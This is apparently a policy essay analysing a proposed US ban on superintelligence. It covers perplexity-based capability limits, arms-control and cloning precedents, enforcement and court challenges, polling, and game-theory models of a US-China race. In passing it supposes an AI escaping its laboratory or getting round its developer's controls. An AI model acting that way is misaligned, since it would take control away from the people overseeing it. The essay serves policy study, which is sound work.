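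OpenAI didn't propose a number for any limit or name an enforcer. Until the proposal has both, a company can endorse it without having to stop anything.

### How perplexity works

People Matters reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it, with other tests, to set the limits. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that really came next:

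perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token at that position. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because better models have lower perplexity, a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

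Developers can forecast this measure, which is a large advantage for a ban. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from smaller training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator could therefore refuse to permit a run before it started, which is much harder with a test of dangerous abilities.

Comparing different companies' models is difficult because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Two models might be equally good at predicting the word "overhang", both giving it a probability of 1/16. If the first treats the word as one token, it scores 16. If the second splits it into "over" and "hang" and gives each part a probability of 1/4, it scores 4. Measuring the error per character removes this difference. But the companies would still have to agree on the text, since computer code is more predictable than poetry,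 and make sure that no model had seen it in training. Fine-tuning a model to be a good assistant can also make it worse at predicting ordinary text without making it less capable.

These discrepancies can easily hide real progress. On the curve Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, ten times more compute cuts the prediction error by about a tenth. Because the error is the logarithm of the perplexity, a perplexity of 10 would fall only to about 8 (10^0.9). In the "overhang" example, splitting the word differently changed the score fourfold.

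Perplexity also can't show how far a model has surpassed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which nobody considers superintelligent. A limit based on perplexity would need other tests to show what a model with a given perplexity can do. Those tests would again have to specify which people the model is compared with, and on which tasks.

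### What earlier bans show

The nearest precedent for banning something in advance is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to permanently blind unaided eyes. The United States cancelled one such weapon the month governments adopted the protocol, and no army has openly fielded one since. The narrow definition let armies keep their laser rangefinders and aiming devices. They also had little reason to cheat, because a soldier with an ordinary rifle can do at least as much damage. Governments would have more reason to cheat on a superintelligence ban, because they would expect much more from the technology. The protocol also allows states to develop and make the forbidden lasers. A ban that allowed this for superintelligence would be useless, because the AI might escape from the laboratory that built it.

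**Human reproductive cloning** had an even clearer definition, since everyone could recognise the birth of a cloned baby. After the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the practice. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001, and almost every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. But the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and Britain, China and others opposed this wider ban. The treaty failed, and in March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. No one has produced a confirmed human clone.

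The cloning negotiations show that governments that agree to ban a final product may well disagree about banning the steps towards it. That is a warning for any proposal, such as the precursor rule, that attaches a ban on useful research to a ban on superintelligence. The good record on cloning is less relevant, because cloning people is difficult, unpopular and not very profitable, while companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. One secret superintelligence could also endanger everyone, whereas a secret clone would wrong a few people.

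The 1993 convention on chemical weapons has the most useful text for drafters. It covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them (precursors), unless someone has them for permitted purposes and in suitable amounts. This wording covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. The convention also lists specific chemicals and precursors and sets quantities above which a factory must declare them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, and companies may make it if they declare it and accept inspections. A superintelligence law could treat precursor traits the same way, with signs of automated research leading first to reporting and inspection, and to prohibition only above a specified level.

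By July 2023, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, but some governments had violated the ban. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. These violations killed people, but the ban remained valuable, whereas a single serious violation may defeat the purpose of a superintelligence ban. Inspectors can also weigh a chemical, but they have no comparable unit for an AI's ability to deceive.

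Governments have had their greatest success with **ozone-depleting chemicals**. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 listed the substances it covered, began with partial cuts, and let the parties tighten the limits as the science improved. Every country joined, partly because members restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer countries to convert their factories. The parties have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

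The trade rules and payments could carry over to AI, but two other conditions would not. Manufacturers had substitutes that kept refrigerators running, but the only substitute for superintelligence is weaker AI, which may not satisfy a company or an army that wants an advantage over its rivals. Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air far from any factory. Data centres are visible from outside, but identifying the kind of model inside them takes inspection methods that are much harder to agree on. The Montreal Protocol's limits also became stricter as evidence accumulated, while OpenAI's would become looser.

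**Biological weapons** are the worst precedent for supporters of a ban. The 1972 convention forbids states to develop or hold germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian enterprise. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The convention defined what was banned by its purpose, which outsiders could not see. A ban defined that way would fail for AI even if everyone were honest, because developers with good intentions could still lose control of what they built.

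The comparison also has a weakness that helps supporters of a ban. Soviet planners thought they could make anthrax and survive having it, whereas Casar compares superintelligence to a race in which the runners fall off a cliff as soon as they cross the finish line. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat than the Soviet Union did, because its own superintelligence would be as dangerous to it as a rival's. But a government that thought it could control the system would have far more reason to cheat, since it would expect a greater advantage than any biological weapon offered.

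## Passing and enforcing the rules in the United States

A ban on superintelligence has no effect until Congress passes it, an agency enforces it and the courts let it stand. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would assign enforcement to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence with unusually strong powers. Getting the bill past President Trump is harder, and probably impossible before his term ends in January 2029.

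### The department and its powers

The president would appoint a secretary to run the department, with a board of experts to advise it, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*. A company would need permission at two stages. Roll Call reports that it would submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. Inspectors could examine the model in between. The Food and Drug Administration already regulates drug companies this way, reviewing their plans for human trials and later the results. But drug reviewers can roughly measure whether patients who take a drug do better than patients who don't, while nobody has an equally good measure of whether a frontier model is safe.

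The department could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, Tom's Guide reports. In an emergency, these orders would matter more than prison sentences because they could take effect the same day. They would apply only to copies the government knew about. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes people would still control it.

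The penalties depend on who broke the law:

- **Companies** could lose their authorisation to operate, forfeit intellectual property and other assets, and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains this as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter.
- **Decision-makers**, and individuals with no company behind them, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they acted recklessly.
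- **Other employees** could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act's penalty is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in making such a weapon.

Dissolution is the hardest of these penalties to use. American companies mostly get their charters from a state, often Delaware, so the statute would have to give a federal court clear power to dissolve them. Banking law provides a partial model, since federal regulators can revoke a national bank's charter after a money-laundering conviction. A court would also have to decide who received the dissolved company's models and data centres. Selling them to a competitor would make the industry more concentrated.

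A penalty that destroys a company is also difficult to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm stopped auditing public companies, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. With that case in mind, prosecutors may hesitate to destroy a company whose models hospitals and banks use every day.

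Smaller penalties, on the other hand, may not deter large companies. The Senate's 2025 bill on AI risk evaluation sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, though a judge could impose more. At the minimum, a full year of violations would cost $365 million, which a company that spends billions on computing could treat as a business expense. Fines set as a share of a company's revenue would probably deter better than either extreme.

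Conservative critics worry more about who would hold these powers. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but questions whether Washington could supervise it competently, and warns that a cabinet agency would politicise decisions about which systems may proceed. The objection about politicisation is stronger, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will and could use approvals to reward friendly companies. An independent commission with members from both parties would be harder to abuse, although the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal.

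### One violation from discovery to punishment

Suppose the pause has ended and a laboratory has permission to train a model for writing software. Two months into the training run, one of its teams puts a saved copy of the model in charge of a small cluster and asks it to find better training methods. Over a weekend the copy designs and runs 400 experiments, and on Monday the team applies the results to the main run. A manager approved the project but none of the individual experiments.

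A banned experiment would not be visible from outside the data centre, which would be busy anyway. The evidence would be in the laboratory's logs, and the people most likely to report the experiment are the engineers who set it up. They risk a ten-year ban from their profession if they admit to it. Unless the statute offers immunity to employees who come forward, most of them will keep quiet, and the department will have to wait for a routine inspection. The logs may be gone by then, so the rules should set a minimum period for keeping them.

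If a laboratory refuses to let inspectors in, they may need a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need one when an owner objects, though it has made exceptions for closely regulated businesses such as mines and gun dealers. Inspectors can usually get the warrant by showing that the visit is part of a regular inspection schedule, so a refusal would delay an inspection more than prevent it.

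The inspectors must then work out whether the copy "automated" AI research, one of the traits the bill forbids. Few people can read such logs well, and laboratories pay them far more than the government does. Computing is expensive too. A bipartisan House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At $2 an hour per chip, the full sum would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year, with nothing left for salaries.

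Next, the department orders the laboratory to disconnect the copy and suspend the main run. The laboratory asks a federal judge to block the order. Its lawyers argue that people chose the goal, approved the project and could have stopped it at any time. To answer them, the department would want to repeat the weekend's work with the same model to see how much the model can do alone. The department should therefore secure a copy of the weights before it orders anyone to delete them, though it would then have to guard a dangerous model itself.

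To send the manager to prison, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model had a forbidden trait and that the manager was reckless, which usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An email from an engineer warning the manager would help the prosecutor a great deal. Without one, the manager could say that nobody had explained how many experiments count as automating research. The chief executive may never have heard of the project. I expect most such cases would end in a settlement, with the company paying a fine and accepting an outside monitor.

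Prosecutors would have an easier case if the law also required a named person to approve every experiment above a certain size and keep a record of each approval. They could then prove a violation by showing that approvals were missing, without having to convince a jury of what kind of model it was.

### Whether the law would survive in court

Vagueness is the bill's weakest point. The Constitution's due process guarantee requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would require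 a harder guess, because nobody has seen a superintelligence.

The government would have a reasonable reply. In 1982 the Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, partly because companies can ask an agency what a rule means, and that requiring a guilty state of mind also makes a vague law easier to defend. The bill has such an agency and a recklessness standard. But the Court tolerates less vagueness when the penalty is prison. It also ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress should expressly authorise the department to define the forbidden traits.

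Companies would also argue that **code is speech**. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, even by posting it on the internet. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement unlawfully restrained the speech of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before that happened. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third held in 2001 that a judge could still bar a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

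By that reasoning, courts would probably uphold limits on training and running large models, because those activities are more like operating a machine than publishing a book. Limits on publishing weights are a harder case. A ban on papers about better training methods would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because those papers are ordinary scientific speech even if a reader could use them to build something dangerous.

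Companies would have less success claiming that the government had **taken their property** without paying for it. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when Kansas prohibited alcohol, because the state was preventing a harmful use. More recently, a federal appeals court rejected claims from gun owners who had to destroy or surrender their bump stocks (devices that let a rifle fire faster). But in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, in that case raisins. The government would therefore probably owe nothing for ordering a company to delete a model, but it could owe a great deal if it took over the model for its own use.

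The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits forfeiture. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare at an airport. Seizing an entire laboratory for experiments that lasted one weekend would be open to the same objection.

### Milder bills and Amodei's proposals

Several other proposals give the government much less power. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the lead sponsor of the 2025 Senate bill on risk evaluation, which relies on federal testing before release. The House draft of June 2026, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is even milder. It would require large developers to report critical safety incidents but leave most safety standards voluntary. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, though states could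 still regulate models after release.

In October, Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی* relayed reports by Reuters and Politico on a bill that would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the results and accept independent evaluators. Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals the company had made earlier in the year. An evaluator who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours after the evaluation to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a judge to stop the model, but no official on their own could halt development, deployment or internal use.

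The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model that got round its developer's controls. Involving a court need not cause long delays, since judges can issue emergency orders within hours. The imminence requirement is a larger weakness, because a laboratory could move towards superintelligence for years without any single model posing an imminent danger. Laboratories could also pay their evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Credit-rating agencies worked on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of them gave generous ratings to keep their customers.

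Amodei's plan of 30 November would intervene earlier, with risk assessments before training and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. Sanders and Casar would instead start from a prohibition and require companies to earn permission, which no evaluation could secure for superintelligence. Amodei's approach is easier to defend in court because it punishes few people for breaking an unclear rule, but it depends much more on the quality of the tests.

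### Counting the votes

Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams. Roll Call quotes him rejecting a "globalist scheme to control" AI and saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, but The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it includes measures against national security risks. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

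The version of the Sanders-Casar bill that Sanders plans to introduce in the new Congress would start again in committee. Democrats will then control the committees and can schedule hearings and votes. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. If the Sanders-Casar bill passed both chambers, Trump would almost certainly veto it. An override would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. No party has held that many seats in both chambers since 1967.

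An override would therefore need many Republicans. At the end of Trump's first term, Congress overrode his veto of the annual defence bill by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. That bill authorised military spending and had passed every year for six decades, so members had strong reasons to save it. A narrow AI provision inside a defence bill would be much more likely to survive a veto than a bill creating a new department with the power to dissolve companies.

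Some Republicans want stricter rules. Hawley's bill is the clearest example, and a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. But opposing a measure that favours the industry is much easier than supporting a ban. Even the House draft will be hard to pass, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, which says the White House has been sceptical of any approach with strict requirements for companies.

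Democrats are not united either. Trahan's draft, Khanna's temporary ban on self-improving AI and the Sanders-Casar bill would lead to quite different laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but a "more measured approach" was necessary. In 2027, supporters could realistically hope for hearings, subpoenas and perhaps mandatory incident reporting. A pause or ban will probably have to wait for a different president. The Los Angeles Times expects AI to be an increasingly prominent issue in the 2028 campaign.

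### What voters say they want

Supporters often point to polls. YouGov, Gallup, the research group Rethink Priorities and the Future of Life Institute have all found that more Americans favor caution than oppose it, and Casar cites a similar result from Data for Progress. The size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked.

| Poll | Sample of US adults | What it asked about | Result |
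|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" | 69% for, 13% against |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 | a pause on AI research, in different words | 51% for, 25% against |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
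| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |
| Data for Progress, 2026, as Casar reports it | not given | an immediate ban | about 70% for, 25% against |

The first two polls took place within weeks of each other, but support differed by 18 percentage points. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter and feared "profound risks", and gave no argument against a pause. The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and people who never want it, so it doesn't show how many favour a permanent ban. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which is much milder than stopping development.

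The first four polls also predate the bill, so they cannot show what people think of 20-year sentences or a chatbot that stops improving. A more useful poll would give half its respondents the safety argument and the other half the argument about China, then ask both groups about the same clause. The existing results are good evidence that most Americans would accept slower development, but weak evidence that they would support any particular law.

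The November 2026 votes on data centres were mostly about local concerns such as electricity bills. Landes argues that a town deciding whether to allow a server campus is making a decision about permits and costs, and that the results give lawmakers leverage over siting, taxes and utilities. The votes are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. They may still help build a coalition, since Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose the data centres, according to Axios.

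### Money on both sides

The industry has spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want light national rules in place of separate state laws. Meta set up its own committees. But Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic also opposes a ban, so its money does not help Sanders.

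In an election about the cost of living, opponents can also argue that more capable AI could lower costs for American families. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, made this argument and called the proposed ban a profound mistake. The argument is stronger against a long pause, which would delay useful products, than against a ban confined to superintelligence. But the precursor rule could also stop models that companies expect to sell next year, which makes that distinction hard to maintain. A shorter bill against self-improving AI would give opponents less to attack, and Republicans could support it with less political risk.

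## Acting alone or waiting for China

The most common objection to an American pause or ban is that China will win if America stops. This objection depends on the assumptions that China would continue and that falling behind would be worse than the risk of building superintelligence. A simple game-theory model shows when each assumption matters.

### A game with two countries

Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The scores here are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a country. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 10 and the other gets −8. If both build, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both countries with −100 instead. The table gives America's average score, and China's is the same with the roles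 reversed.

| America | China | No risk | p = 2% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| builds | holds | 10 | 7.8 | −12 |
| holds | builds | −8 | −9.8 | −26.4 |
| builds | builds | 1 | −1.0 | −19.2 |

At 2%, building is better for America whatever China does. America gets 7.8 instead of 3 if China holds, and −1.0 instead of −9.8 if China builds. China faces the same choice, so both build and get −1.0, although each would get 3 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a country certain that the other would hold would gain by building.

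At p = 20%, building alone scores −12, so a country that expects the other to hold should hold too. If it expects the other to build, it should also build, because the catastrophe may happen anyway and building would at least keep it from falling behind. Each country therefore needs only assurance that the other will hold. On these scores, it should hold if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that the other will. At p = 10%, the threshold rises to 67%.

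The switch comes where building against a rival that holds is worth exactly as much as holding:

10(1 − p) − 100p = 3

This gives p = 7/110, or about 6.4%. The result depends heavily on the scores. If a catastrophe scored −1,000, the switch would come at about 0.7%. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a fuller model, in which two firms keep improving a dangerous technology and can stop at any time.

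Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk. If Washington put the risk at 20% and Beijing put it at 2%, Beijing would build advanced AI whatever Washington did, and Washington's best response would be to build it too. Convincing the other government that the danger is real may therefore do more to restrain it than any promise would.

The game makes several simplifying assumptions. The countries choose once, without seeing each other's progress, and each acts as a single person, although companies do most of the building. Building always succeeds, and the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country builds or both do. This last assumption matters most. If each project carried a separate 20% chance of catastrophe, two projects would bring a 36% chance. Joining the race would then score −35.4, which is worse than the −26.4 from holding alone, so America should stop even if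 China carried on. With these scores, the same conclusion holds whenever each project's risk is above about 8.9%.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also consider how far ahead the leading country is. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.) In their model, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and racing is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level, because either could win by cutting corners. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the country behind keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. They conclude that a moratorium can serve both countries' interests if both regard loss of control as bad enough, but they concede that the scope for one currently looks limited. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race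 however large the shared catastrophe is. In the game above, that happens only if each country is sure enough that the other will build.

### How a race adds to the danger

The risk in the two-country game is fixed, but competition could raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

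If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and each plays its best strategy against the others, the risk of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if that is negative. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the example know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to keep it. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that takes big risks is then less likely to win.

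This seems to be an argument against inspections, which might show each government how far the other had got. But the teams in Armstrong and his colleagues' model cannot agree to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop, and quick detection helps because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and will stop too once the risk is high enough. If detection is slow, both may race until disaster. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can backfire, because each is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Inspectors should therefore show each side quickly whether the other has stopped, while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

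### The size of the American lead

Most analysts measure the lead by how many months ago the best American models could do what the best Chinese models do now. For general capability, Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, also uses such an index and examines Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot announced in July. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only the ability to attack computer systems. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares newer models than the others.

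| What the estimate compares | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap on those tasks has narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from this about other abilities.

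Some reports suggest that the US lead has almost gone. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* attributes the same figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on the LiveBench test. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). But these percentages don't measure the lead in time, and good models tend to get similar high scores on an easy test. On a broader index that Tom's Hardware cites, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 28%.

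Estimates in months can also mislead. Epoch AI finds that models with published weights, many of them Chinese, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on its index. It also finds that the best models gain 14 points a year, which would make 8 points nearly seven months of progress. Estimates also depend on when the latest model was released. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes how American policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months until Kimi K3 appeared. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months if curbs on distillation slow Chinese developers further.

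America's advantage in chips is larger. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the AI clusters they counted, and China had 15%. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other Asian countries, but the Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed new models as a result.

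More chips do not guarantee a long lead in models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months later, took roughly a hundredth as much compute, and scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. Chips would matter more once AI systems did the research themselves.

### How long a lone pause could last

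If America stopped today, its lead would last until China reached today's American level. That can take longer than the months shown in the table, which measure past gaps. scaling01 projected that the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, after 8.6 and 8.8 months. The plausible range was about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

A complete American halt could therefore last about nine months, or perhaps anywhere from six to 12, before the best Chinese model caught up. If American developers worked at half speed instead, their lead would last about 18 months, but they would lose the same nine months of progress. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week postponement, that would use up about a sixth of the nine-month lead.

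These figures assume that China keeps its present pace. It might slow down during an American halt, because Chinese developers appear to learn partly from American models. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused them of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times, although several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. American companies also have unreleased models, which would make their real lead longer. But engineers and customers might leave those companies during a long halt.

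The Sanders-Casar pause would probably outlast America's lead over China if it continued until a new federal department was fully staffed. China would only have matched models that already exist, and America could resume with far more chips, so China wouldn't have won. Losing the lead would do the most damage if one side was about to build superintelligence, which is roughly when pausing is best in Bostrom's model.

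### Stopping first

The United States could stop alone and invite China to follow. The main objection is that China would take the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The best reply is that America could limit the loss by announcing a date, say four months away, when it would resume unless China had stopped too. A short halt would also give Beijing evidence that Washington takes the danger seriously. Suppose that, in the game at p = 20%, China will certainly build if America does. Stopping first is then worthwhile for America if China is at least about 24% likely to follow. At p = 2%, China would have no reason to follow.

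In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. The 18-month pause barely changed the balance of power because both countries already had enormous arsenals. If the United States alone paused AI development for that long, it would lose its whole lead over China.

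### Stopping only if China does

Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis and Amodei favour halting jointly over halting alone, though Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Preferring a joint halt protects the lead and is consistent with the game whenever p is above 6.4%.

The United States and China can each sincerely offer to stop if the other goes first, and neither will ever stop. A company that thinks a joint halt is impossible can also support one without expecting to give anything up.

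Neither government would have to stop first if both agreed to stop on the same date. If the first halt lasted only a few weeks, a country whose rival cheated would lose little, but the governments would need inspections to detect cheating within those weeks. Negotiations would also take time, and developers would keep improving their models in the meantime.

### Lengthening the lead with export controls

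Amodei would keep the US lead over China as large as possible through export controls and measures against distillation, then use it to slow down safely. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If a larger lead is always better, the slowdown never comes. Some ways to widen the lead, such as letting AI improve itself, would also bring on the danger the slowdown is meant to prevent.

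Congress could answer Qian by setting the threshold for slowing down in advance. For instance, a law could require American companies to slow down whenever CAISI measured a lead over China of more than nine months. But officials worried about China would want to raise the threshold as soon as the lead reached it.

People also disagree about how well the controls work. Zhipu's reported delays suggest that they are having an effect. But Mint reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese companies are finding ways round them, by building alternatives and adapting their models to the chips they have.

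Export controls could make a treaty harder to reach. Beijing may suspect that the United States is restricting its access to chips to keep it in second place. The controls also push developers such as DeepSeek towards Huawei's chips, which American suppliers don't sell and so can't count. But a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from a joint halt, and Washington could offer to relax the controls in return. The United States used a lead this way in 1922, when it gave up battleships it was already building in exchange for limits on the British and Japanese fleets. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's partly because it couldn't afford an unlimited race.

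Export controls on chips will probably help secure a treaty only if the United States is willing to trade them away. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, signing would not improve China's access to chips.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a country to sabotage a rival's AI project, for example with a cyberattack, if it sees that the rival is close to dominance. If both countries know this, neither gains much by racing. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that describing it is not a call for attacks.

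In the two-country game, sabotage lowers the value of building alone. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the builder with 0. At p = 2%, building alone is worth 7.8 without sabotage, but its expected value falls below the 3 from holding if sabotage succeeds more than 62% of the time. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would hold if it were assured that the other would too.

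*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict and would only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. A government also has to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. This is harder to detect than a missile launch, because a data centre where an AI has begun to improve itself looks from outside like any other busy data centre.

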